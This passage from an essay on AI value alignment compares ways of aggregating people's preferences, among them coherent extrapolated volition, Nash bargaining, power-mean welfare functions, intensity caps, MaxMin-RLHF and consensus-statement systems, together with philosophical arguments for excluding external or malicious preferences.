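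Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. But they doubt that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all, partly because there are "sociopaths and sadists in our ranks". A parliament that represents every living person probably contains some delegates who want suffering for its own sake, though a parliament of moral theories may contain few.

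### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the superintelligence would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only where most people's improved wishes agreed. For example, it would prevent extinction if nearly everyone would want that, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings if people would still disagree about them. The entry recommends CEV only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and not for a first attempt.

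According to Arbital's entry on CEV, a few people with a strong preference might outweigh a majority with a weak one, and the entry cites Bostrom's parliament as a way to allow this. An animal-rights activist would not have to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Once a superintelligence could provide for people, most of them would presumably gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent the harm.

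The entry also describes a case in which this protection fails. Suppose that 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would like to own artificial people as slaves, and want it enough to outbid the minority who object. The slaves have no delegates of their own, so their interests count only through the people who care about them. This is tyranny of the majority, even though the bargaining takes into account how strongly people want things.

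### Cederborg's fanatics

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that the pretence of a lottery gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and that the delegates take a single vote on which successor AI to build. A tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. The negotiation then goes as follows:

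- The fanatics' delegates expect even a few votes for the maximum punishment to give it some chance of happening, so they plan to vote for it.
- They would give up this small chance in return for a high probability of a lesser punishment.
- The heretics' delegates also believe in the lottery. If the maximum punishment is bad enough, they prefer certain lesser punishment to a small risk of it.
- Both sides vote for the lesser punishment, which wins.

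The lesser punishment can still be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse. A rule against insincere threats would not help, because a delegate who voted for the maximum punishment would be sincerely carrying out the fanatics' wishes.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad for its victims as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1 to each of the other 99 per cent, and let it be worth 0 to them if the fanatics use the whole future for their own purposes without hurting anyone. If a random person becomes dictator, the 99 per cent can expect

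0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would therefore rather give the fanatics the entire future than leave the outcome to chance. Yudkowsky said this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

The calculation assumes that the other 99 per cent agree on what heaven is. If each person's ideal future were worth only 0.5 to the others, a hell about 50 times as bad would be enough. The majority might not have to concede everything the calculation shows it would accept, because the fanatics also have a reason to compromise. They expect only a 1 per cent chance of getting their way.

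To see how the Nash solution would divide the future, suppose the fanatics assign a value of 0 to heaven for everyone else, 0.5 to owning the whole future and 1 to hell for everyone else. Suppose also that each side's utility is proportional to its share of the future and that each person has equal bargaining weight.

| How many times worse hell is than heaven is good | What the 99 per cent expect without agreement | Share of the future that the 1 per cent get |
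|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 3% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 12% |
| 5,000 | −49.01 | 52% |
| 9,801 | −97.02 | 100% |

In Yudkowsky's example, the fanatics would get about 3 per cent of the future instead of all of it. But their share rises steadily with the harm they would do, which supports Cederborg's main point. If fanatics make up a small share ε of the population, the majority would rather surrender everything than have no agreement once hell is roughly 1/ε times as bad as heaven is good. Under the Nash solution, the majority does so once hell is roughly 1/ε² times as bad. Equal weights therefore help a great deal, but a severe enough threat can still win the fanatics everything.

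### Would such preferences survive reflection?

CEV uses the wishes that people would have after reflection, which might no longer be fanatical. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but could be dissuaded by learning how revenge affects a civilisation in the long run. A person who wants to punish heretics because of a mistaken belief about God might also change their mind after learning the truth. Extrapolation could also remove differences caused by people's upbringing and the order in which they heard arguments.

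But some people may want wrongdoers to suffer without being mistaken about any facts, and Cederborg argues that moral feelings attached directly to a particular outrage could be very stable. Reflection would have to change the minds of all or nearly all the people who hold such views. A designer could choose a form of extrapolation that always removed cruelty, but would then be deciding in advance which values people could end up with.

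### Does it matter if fanatics are rare?

Fanatics who are rare have few votes, but their rarity is a good defence only if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. The expected harm from a random dictator is the fanatics' share of the population multiplied by how bad their hell would be. Fanatics who make up one in a million people therefore add as much expected harm as fanatics who make up 1 per cent, if the rarer group's hell is 10,000 times worse.

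There may be such a limit. In evolved animals, the worst pain seems much more intense than the greatest pleasure, but future minds might have happiness and suffering of similar strength. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the 99 per cent would expect 0.98 without an agreement, and the fanatics in the example above would get about 2 per cent of the future. However, fanatics who controlled an AI could create minds that suffer more. Cederborg imagines a lesser punishment in which the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them all for 10¹⁵ subjective years. Someone whose concern for others has an upper limit might not find this 10¹⁵ times worse than torturing one mind, but the designer cannot assume that everyone's concern has such a limit.

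### Changing the disagreement point

The most direct response is to drop the random dictator, as Yudkowsky suggests. Cederborg replies that if delegates knew an ordinary vote would decide the outcome, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, as with the 51 per cent who mildly prefer to persecute the other 49. This is a serious objection to ordinary voting, but designers have other choices. The table below gives the Nash solution for the three policies and for Yudkowsky's example, using the same assumptions about the fanatics as before.

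| If there is no agreement | Choice among the three policies | Share of the future that the 1 per cent get |
|---|---|---|
| A majority decides | A | 0% |
| Everyone gets their worst option | B (96%), A (4%), C (0.2%) | 100% |
| A random person decides | A (60%), B (39%), C (1%) | 3% |
| Nothing changes | The existing policy | 1% |

A majority vote gives a small group of fanatics no power, but it leaves the forty with A and would let the 51 impose their choice on the 49. Bargaining doesn't change this, because the majority already has what it wants.

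Starting everyone from their worst option works well for the three policies but terribly for Yudkowsky's example. The 99 per cent now start from hell instead of a 1 per cent chance of it, so they give up everything to escape. Ignoring options that benefit nobody does not help, because the fanatics want the others in hell.

Choosing a dictator at random gives minorities influence in proportion to their size, but it becomes dangerous when someone with even a small chance of being chosen would use the power to do enormous harm.

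*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) considers a related form of bargaining in which each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to their credence in it. A similar rule for people would divide the future's resources equally among them and let them trade. But if fanatics with 1 per cent of the resources could do 1 per cent of the harm they would do with all of them, the others would again expect 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. An equal division helps only if people cannot use their shares to hurt others.

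### Allowing only improvements for everyone

Keeping things as they are until everyone agrees removes the fanatics' threat, since nobody starts with any risk of hell. In the table, the fanatics get 1 per cent of the future, which matches their share of the population. But this default, like a supermajority rule, also protects existing injustices. If the AI system already follows policy A, the sixty will never agree to B, and someone in agony would have to wait for the consent of people who would lose a small convenience by helping.

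Bargaining also rewards spite. Suppose an AI can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who dislikes each cake that a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. Giving the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one leaves everyone better off than having no cakes. The fanatic gets more than half because he resents the others having any. In Yudkowsky's example, if the 1 per cent valued heaven for everyone else at −1 compared with having no AI, they would get 67 per cent of the future instead of 1 per cent.

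Cederborg thinks that no improvement would be acceptable to everyone among billions of people. He imagines Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and that one that doesn't is unethical. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. If even one heretic strongly objects to being punished, no AI can satisfy both Bob and the heretic.

Cederborg argues that Bob can consistently tolerate unpunished heretics now but reject an AI that leaves them unpunished, because people often believe that power creates duties. For example, they might blame a trained firefighter more than another passer-by for walking past a burning building. Bob might still change his mind on reflection, or accept a plan to create many modest AI systems, none of which decides the fate of the world. Cederborg doubts that this plan would satisfy him, since creating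 those systems would itself shape the future. Cederborg's argument does not prove that people like Bob exist, but one such person would be enough for it to work, and a rule that lets any single person stop everything is hard to defend even if most people are reasonable.

A designer could ignore Bob and require improvements only for everyone else. Cederborg expects the outcome to depend heavily on people who are almost as inflexible as Bob but can just barely be bribed, because everyone else needs their consent.

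The other option is to restrict whose wishes count, or which ones. For the case in which 90 per cent of people want slaves, Arbital suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result for all of humanity. After a rejection, the AI works out a new result, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated wishes that, given unchecked power, would lead to action with no concern for others. After a second rejection, the AI shuts down. The check might catch a future designed around punishment, and the filter would remove many of Cederborg's fanatics. But the check gives the small group that happened to build the AI a veto over everyone's future, and a fanatic who believes that punishment is good for heretics might pass the filter. Cederborg would instead give each person a say over which preferences about them the AI takes into account.

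## Welfare functions that limit both failures

If every option gives each person a positive utility, and zero marks the same level for everyone, a designer can, without any negotiation, multiply people's utilities and choose the option with the largest product. For the 100 people sharing an AI system, that option is B, so the product avoids both failures in this case. The product belongs to a family of social welfare functions that ranges from the plain sum to a rule that considers only the worst-off person. Within this family, a designer can choose how much extra weight to give people with low utility, but no choice of weight completely removes the danger from extreme preferences.

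### The power-mean family

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used this family to choose among statements that a language model had written for a group. Its formula is

W(x) = [(u₁(x)^(1−α) + u₂(x)^(1−α) + … + uₙ(x)^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The parameter α, which can be zero or any positive number, measures aversion to inequality:

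- At α = 0, W is the average utility, which ranks options in the same way as the sum.
- At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W takes the value it approaches there, the geometric mean. This ranks options in the same way as the Nash product with a disagreement point of zero.
- As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest utility that anyone gets, which is the score that maximin uses. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that institutions should do the most for the worst-off.

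A small gain for someone with utility u counts (v/u)^α times as much as the same gain for someone with utility v. Under policy A, each of the sixty has 3 units and each of the forty has 1. A small gain for one of the forty therefore counts as much as the same gain for one of the sixty at α = 0, three times as much at α = 1 and nine times as much at α = 2.

The table gives each policy's score under three members of the family and under the trimmed mean and the median, which Szabo and colleagues proposed for moral theories. The last column gives the smallest number of people who would have to be in the forty's position for B to beat A, with everyone's stakes kept the same.

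| Rule | A | B | C | Choice | Smallest group that gets B instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 2.20 | 4.80 | 10.50 | C | 12 |
| Geometric mean, or Nash product (α = 1) | 1.93 | 3.65 | 0.54 | B | 16 |
| Lowest utility, or maximin | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | B | 1 |
| 10 per cent trimmed mean | 2.25 | 4.63 | 0.5 | B | 19 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | A | 50 |

The Nash product, maximin and the trimmed mean all choose B, but they would protect different minorities. The trimmed mean discards the ten highest and ten lowest utilities for each policy, so it would not protect a group of 12 to 18 people, even though the group's combined loss exceeds the majority's gain. The Nash product compares ratios instead of differences. It protects a minority only if the group is slightly larger than the sum requires, because the one unit each majority member gains is a 50% increase on the 2 units they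 have under B. Maximin protects even one person, however much the other 99 lose.

Some aversion to inequality also helps to distinguish helping someone who is badly off from enriching someone who is already well off, which the sum cannot do. Suppose the system has adopted B and a proposed change would reduce the utility of each of 99 people by 1 per cent. In one case, the change raises the remaining person's utility from 0.01 to 9. In another, it raises that person's utility from 9 to 1,000. Both changes increase the sum and the product of utilities. At α = 2, the first change increases welfare as the rule measures it, and the second reduces it. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks that a person in agony has a stronger claim than Nozick's utility monster.

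### Fanatical influence at the low end

B overtakes C once α exceeds about 0.18, so a little inequality aversion is enough to stop C from winning. But a higher α also gives more influence to anyone whom an option would leave with almost nothing.

Suppose B gives one of the forty a utility of 10⁻⁶⁰ instead of 9, and nothing else changes. The product for B falls to 2⁶⁰ × 9³⁹ × 10⁻⁶⁰, or about 0.00002, while the product for A is still 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, so A wins. One person has vetoed B, and the other thirty-nine lose eight units of utility each.

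The next table shows how extreme one person's utility must be to change the outcome at each end, if everyone else's stays the same.

| Inequality aversion | Utility from C at which one person makes C beat B | Utility from B at which one person makes A beat B |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (sum) | above 430.5 | impossible |
| α = 0.5 | above about 18,200 | impossible |
| α = 1 (Nash product) | above about 10⁸⁶ | below about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
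| α = 2 | impossible | below about 0.04 |
| Maximin | impossible | below 1 |

When α is below 1, a rise in one person's utility can raise the score without limit, but a fall to zero can lower it only so far. When α is above 1, the reverse is true. At exactly 1, one person can move the score without limit in either direction, although moving it far takes extremely large or small utilities. So a designer who raises α to reduce the influence of people with enormous gains gives that influence to people whom some option would leave with almost nothing.

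Whether this is a failure depends on why the person's utility is so low. If B would ruin someone, a rule that rejects B protects a minority of one. But a believer might sincerely regard life under an AI system that permits blasphemy as almost worthless, even if the system doesn't affect the believer's own life. The believer would then have the same fanatical influence as before, through a very small number instead of a very large one. People who want to exaggerate can also adapt to maximin by claiming that every option except their favourite leaves them with nothing.

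Utilities as small as 10⁻⁶⁰ can arise from an ordinary technical choice. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) represent each member of a group by a language model. For part of their work, a person's utility from a statement is the probability that this model would write it word for word. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the statement's tokens, which are words or parts of words. A statement of sixty tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, therefore has a utility of 10⁻⁶⁰.

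The Nash product ignores the scale of each person's utilities, so small numbers alone do no harm. A person can veto an option only if it is far worse for them than another, which can easily happen with these utilities. If a person's model assigns each token of one statement half the probability it assigns each token of another, then over 100 tokens the first statement's utility is lower by a factor of about 10³⁰, so a mild distaste for the wording could become a veto.

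Blair and Larson avoid this problem by choosing a lottery over statements instead of a single statement. They pick the lottery with the largest product of expected utilities, which is in the ex ante core. The core is defined by what a group could achieve with its share of the probability. A group with 30 per cent of the members, for example, could assign 30 per cent of the probability to any statements it liked, but would get nothing from the rest. The lottery is in the core if no group of any size could use its share in this way to make at least one member better off and none worse off. Always choosing the favourite statement of a 51 per cent bloc would fail this test if the other 49 per cent got nothing from it.

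Allowing lotteries would also weaken the veto over policy B. If one of the thirty-nine gets a utility of 10⁻⁶⁰ from B, the Nash lottery gives B a probability of about 89 per cent, A about 10 per cent and C about half a per cent. The objector no longer decides the outcome, but one person in 100 has still shifted the probabilities by about ten percentage points. And if the lottery is drawn only once, the 100 people may have to live with A or C.

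The Nash product also depends on where zero is. Adding 300 units to everyone's utility under every policy changes nobody's preferences and none of the gaps between policies, but C then has the highest Nash product. This is because the other 99 people each lose only a tiny fraction of their utility under C, while the one person still has more than four times as much as under B. In bargaining, the disagreement point serves as zero. At values such as α = 2, a designer has to choose both a zero and a common unit for everyone.

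### Capping intensity

A more direct approach is to keep the sum and limit how much any person's preference can count. Let the largest loss that the rule will count be 1 unit. Suppose that each member of a majority gains d units from a proposal, where d is no more than 1, and that each member of a minority loses as much as the rule allows. If the minority makes up a share s of the population, the sum rejects the proposal when

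s × 1 > (1 − s) × d, or equivalently s > d/(1 + d).

| Each majority member's gain, as a share of the cap | Smallest minority that can prevail |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

With a cap, a group smaller than these shares cannot override everyone else, however intense its preferences. The minimum size needed rises as the majority's own stake rises. If everyone's stake is at or above the cap, adding up the capped stakes gives the same result as majority rule.

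In the example of the three policies, the cap could be almost anything. If the rule compares the policies in pairs and counts no difference above the cap, B beats both rivals for any cap between 1.5 and 421.5 units. Below 1.5, the forty cannot outweigh the sixty. Above 421.5, the one person can outweigh everyone else. Designers who disagreed widely about the right cap would still agree on B. (Capping each comparison separately can make the results run in cycles. Limiting the utilities themselves to a fixed range avoids this.)

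Real decisions may leave a much narrower range, in which case it matters who sets the cap. A majority that knows which decisions are coming has a reason to ask for a low cap. If each of its members gains a tenth of the cap, a minority of just over 9 per cent can stop them, but halving the cap raises this to nearly 17 per cent. A small group with strong convictions would ask for a high cap to increase its own influence. Setting the cap before anyone knows which decisions will arise would make such bargaining harder, although people who expect always to be in the majority would still prefer a low one.

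A cap disadvantages very small groups with a great deal at stake. Suppose an AI system has a million users, and 5,000 of them need one of its features in order to speak. Removing the feature would make the system slightly faster, which is worth 0.1 units to each of the other users. Their combined gain is 995,000 × 0.1 = 99,500 units. If each person's loss is capped at 1 unit, the 5,000 users' losses count for at most 5,000 units in total. The total gain is about 20 times larger, so the feature would be removed however bad it is to be unable to speak.

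Raising the cap to 20 would protect them. It would also let 5,000 people with an equally strong religious objection to the feature get it removed, if keeping it was worth only 0.1 units to each of the others. The cap depends on the strength of a preference and not the reason for it, so it cannot protect one group without giving the other the same power.

A designer could cap utilities in the Nash product too, as long as there is also a floor. Suppose the rule treats any utility below 0.1 as 0.1 and any utility above 10 as 10. One person can then change the product by a factor of at most 100. The person with utility 10⁻⁶⁰ can no longer veto B, and nobody can make C win with a huge number. If a proposal would raise everyone else's utility by 10 per cent, it takes about 2 per cent of the population to stop it, even if each of them would fall from the cap to the floor. This limits influence at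 both ends, but the rule no longer distinguishes between having very little and having nothing, a difference that matters most to people in the worst conditions.

### Consensus statements

Researchers have tried several of these rules in AI systems, mostly in low-stakes settings. Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups, to help train and evaluate a system that writes consensus statements. Each person wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements from the group's opinions. A reward model then predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined these predictions to choose a statement.

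Participants preferred statements from the version that maximised average predicted agreement to those of ordinary prompted models more than 70 per cent of the time. On questions that initially divided a group, at least one of its statements won everyone's support in 41 per cent of cases. The statements also reflected the particular people in the group. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members rated the result about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the other members did.

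Bakker and colleagues then compared the average, the Nash product and maximin as ways of choosing among the drafts. They expected each rule to do best by its own standard, so that maximin would produce the highest rating from the least satisfied member. But the only statistically significant difference was that the least satisfied member rated statements chosen by the average higher than those chosen by maximin.

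The drafts may have been too similar for the rule to matter. Suppose five people rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and all rate another 5. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher product and minimum. A model that has learned to write agreeable statements may rarely produce the first kind. Errors in the predicted ratings could also have hidden a small effect. The ratings ran only from 1 to 7, so nobody could express a preference hundreds of times stronger than another person's. The experiment gives designers little reason to think the choice of welfare function would be harmless when a decision threatens someone's livelihood.

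The Habermas machine, which several of the same researchers built next, chooses among its drafts using the Schulze method instead of a welfare function. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the system, favours rankings because they avoid interpersonal comparisons and leave people less room to exaggerate. But rankings don't show how much each person has at stake, so the machine would choose A from the three policies.

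Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked one participant in each of 75 groups to act as a mediator and write statements that competed with the machine's (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). The other participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

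To measure the minority's influence more directly, the researchers used software to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers, then placed them all on a line from agreement to disagreement with the proposal. They then calculated which mixture of the majority's and the minority's positions came closest to each statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. Their weight rose to 0.36 after members criticised the first statement and the machine revised it.

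The evidence supports a narrower claim than Tessler and colleagues' conclusion that the machine avoids the tyranny of the majority. As Chooi and colleagues objected, the finding holds only on average. The groups also had about five members, so a minority was usually one or two people, and the experiment didn't test how the machine treats a group that makes up 1 per cent of a population. A statement's position on the line also doesn't show how much the minority cared. After the discussions, the majority had grown in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority had grown in 20 to 26 per cent. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, so these shifts aren't evidence of tyranny either.

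In 2025, Blair and Larson applied maximin while a statement is being written rather than to finished drafts. Their system searches token by token for a statement that does best for the least satisfied member. Its statements had better worst-case results than those from several alternatives, including the Habermas machine, perhaps because a search during writing can reach statements that would never appear among 16 drafts. The result suggests that the welfare function can matter after all, but Blair and Larson measured satisfaction using the language models that stood in for the participants. People's own ratings might not have shown the same improvement.

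### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to chatbot training. The method first sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group, reassigning annotators until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in repeated steps. Each step finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score, with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

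The paper first proves an "impossibility result" for training with a single reward model. It shows that the gap between the resulting chatbot and the one that would suit a group best has a minimum size, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the annotators falls. This is a useful account of how a minority loses out, but the name overstates the result, because any single chatbot, including one trained with maximin, will fall short of what suits each group best when groups want incompatible things.

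In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to settle because each group was almost indifferent to what the other wanted.

The larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and pairs of groups with different tastes. In one pair, when the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49 per cent, and at ten to one it was 42 per cent, worse than chance. The next table shows, for three pairs, how often each trained chatbot beat the original model by each group's standards. In the ten-to-one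 column, the larger group comes first.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, ten to one | One reward model, equal numbers | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% and 45.1% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% and 46.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% and 45.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

The smaller group does 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward model trained on lopsided data, and the larger group does no worse. But Chakraborty and colleagues learned the separate reward models from evenly split users, so a single model trained on equal numbers from each group is probably the fairer comparison, and the improvement over that model is much smaller. Each figure comes from only 50 test questions, so the margin of error is larger than most of these differences. GPT-4 also played both the annotators and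 the judge, so no people evaluated whether the results suited them better.

Maximin across groups has problems that these tests could not reveal. Group size no longer matters once the method has learned the reward models, so if 1 per cent of users form a group that almost nothing satisfies, training will keep prioritising them at everyone else's expense. If the method instead places these users in a larger group, it averages their preferences with the others', and theirs may be lost. The number of groups therefore partly determines who is protected, and the researchers set it to two in the experiments.

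Deciding which group has the lowest reward also requires someone to choose a zero for each group, as with the power means. That zero can't be inferred from comparisons between outputs, which show only the gaps between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would not change any of its predictions, but it could stop that group from counting as the worst off.

### Later measures of a fair share

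*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) deals with the missing zero by comparing each group's welfare with what it would get from the best lottery over outputs that the system could have chosen for that group alone. It gives guarantees for all the groups at once. An earlier method, group robust preference optimisation, instead trains a model to reduce its largest error in predicting any group's choices. A small prediction error does not show that a group is well served, so the newer measure is closer to what a minority would care about.

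Such guarantees have to be modest when people strongly disagree. If two groups want opposite answers and get nothing from each other's, a system that gives one group 70 per cent of its best result can give the other at most 30 per cent. With ten groups that each want a different answer, the best equal guarantee is 10 per cent. A single fanatic would receive the same guarantee as a group of a million people unless the designer also takes group size into account.

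*GTAlign* (2025) rewards a chatbot for the product of two scores, one for the user and one for the chatbot itself, instead of their sum, and reports that this raised overall welfare by 7.2 per cent on average. Because only one of the two parties is a person, the result provides little evidence about conflicts between people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare functions at an earlier stage, to decide whose feedback developers should pay to collect. That could help a group whose preferences the reward model predicts badly, such as the smaller groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, but developers would still have to decide how much those preferences should count.

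Most of this work is still at the research stage. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses MaxMin-RLHF as part of a mathematical approach to balancing several goals, but notes that developers do not usually train chatbots this way. The proof that training converges under this approach relies on assumptions that large neural networks do not satisfy.

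A different rule is already widely used in Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts and rate whether other users' notes are helpful. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, the system estimates how much of each rating comes from shared ideology, removes that part, and publishes a note only if its remaining score is high enough. A note that only one camp likes is therefore not published, however large the camp is or however strongly its members feel. But the ratings do not measure how much a false post harms the people it describes. If one camp likes the post and rejects every correction, the system does not publish any of them.

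## Keeping some matters out of the aggregation

A social welfare function depends on how much each person gains or loses, but not on why. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) illustrates this with an example from Sen. In one outcome, a government takes wealth from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both cases, the sum of utilities, the Nash product and maximin all score the two outcomes equally. Anyone who thinks the torture is worse has to consider where the utilities come from.

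Capping strong preferences does not help when the objectionable ones are weak but numerous. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that they dislike even knowing it is there. Removing the minority could then increase total utility. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no actual Nazi had desires intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that numbers can make up for intensity. If removal takes 1,000 units of utility from each victim and gives each prejudiced person 0.01, total utility rises once there are more than 100,000 prejudiced people for each victim. If an AI system summed the preferences of a billion users this way, the mild prejudice of the rest could outweigh the ruin of almost 10,000 of them.

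Perhaps the aggregation rule should decide less. A designer could leave some preferences out of the count, give each person control over certain matters, or avoid a shared decision by giving everyone their own version of the system.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out what he called external preferences. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short online summary of his view, these are preferences about what other people do or get, while personal preferences are about what the person who holds them does or gets.

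In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin imagines a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. Suppose Sarah and Tom both need a clinic's last appointment, which is worth 3 units to her and 5 to him. Tom should get it, but if three of Sarah's friends each gain one unit from her getting it, she wins 6 to 5 because more people love her.

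Dworkin had earlier called this a form of double counting. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that it counts nobody's preferences twice, and that ignoring the friends' wishes would give them less than their due. Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes, because someone who votes for Sarah uses up a vote, while someone who reports an extra preference to a system that adds up utilities gives up nothing. This is a good reply for a plain sum, but it fails if the system rescales everyone's utilities or gives everyone a fixed budget of credits, because friends who use their influence for Sarah then have less for themselves.

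His main argument is about consistency. He thought utilitarianism was attractive because it weighs everyone's preferences equally. A Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews rejects that principle. If utilitarians count this wish as a reason to give Jews less, they help to fulfil his theory, which must be false if theirs is true. Unlike Hare's reply, this argument protects a tiny minority from a majority of any size.

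External preferences are often hard to identify. People who object to pornographic posters on the street may dislike how they look, worry about their children or despise the customers, and Dworkin doubted that even the objectors could separate these motives. He therefore allowed restrictions based on mixed motives if they do no serious damage to the people they restrict. The difficulty is greater for an AI system trained on comparisons. A rater who marks down a story about a gay couple may find it dull or may despise gay people, and the label is the same either way. A developer could ask raters for their reasons, but prejudiced raters would soon learn to give acceptable ones.

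Harsanyi drew the line more narrowly, excluding only clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. A sadist's other preferences would still count. He argued that moral duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

Under Harsanyi's version, Sarah's friends can influence the decision, but so can the believer who wants policy C on religious grounds, since that person may feel no malice. Excluding malice therefore excludes the preferences of sadists but not those of sincere fanatics. Dworkin's version excludes both, but it also seems to exclude the preferences of people who speak up for others.

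### Advocates for people and animals

Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, made this objection in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, writing that any argument for a welfare programme or for charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied to a similar objection from Hart in a 1981 essay. He said that people may campaign and vote for welfare, foreign aid or conservation, but the number of people who support these policies out of conviction is not part of the case for them. The liberals who helped to repeal England's laws against homosexual relationships in 1967 did not argue that repeal was popular, and their case would have been just as strong if almost no heterosexuals had supported repeal.

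This reply suits citizens, who can listen to an argument and change their minds, but it is less useful for an AI system that only combines preferences. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, describes other options for such a system. If two people want different holidays, it should look for a fair compromise. But two people who disagree about whether they ought to give their holiday money to charity may have the same desires and differ only about what is right. The system could then apply a moral theory, look for a compromise, or treat people's convictions as evidence about the truth. The last option is closest to Dworkin's view because it treats a conviction as something that may be correct or mistaken. The number of people who share a conviction still matters, since the system has to decide how much one more person's agreement should count as evidence.

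Animals cannot make arguments or report preferences. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that an aggregate of everyone's values could include "torture puppies every other Saturday" if some member of society believed in it. Dworkin's version would count a person's wish to do this, because it is a personal preference, but would ignore a neighbour's wish to spare the puppies, because that preference is external. No opposing preference would then be counted. Harsanyi's version avoids this result if cruelty to animals counts as antisocial. A designer could also give the puppies standing by counting their suffering directly, which would protect them even if no human cared about them.

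Somebody has to decide who has standing, and Baum points out that consulting society's combined values would be circular, because those values depend on who has standing. Deciding which preferences to exclude raises the same problem. If a majority may vote on which wishes are antisocial, it can declare a minority's wishes antisocial. If the designers decide, they impose their own values, and many people favour aggregation in order to avoid that. Baum also warns that designers could bias the result by giving standing only to their allies. A short public list of exclusions, such as wishes for another person's pain, would leave less room for abuse than a general power to remove bad preferences.

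### Rights against a unanimous preference

A designer could instead count every preference but give each person the final say on certain matters, such as what they read. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that such rights can conflict with preferences everyone shares, even if only two people have them and each has the final say over just one pair of options.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude read it.

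| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The conflict arises as follows:

- Prude has the final say on whether Prude reads the book, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
- Lewd has the final say on whether Lewd reads it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
- Both of them prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

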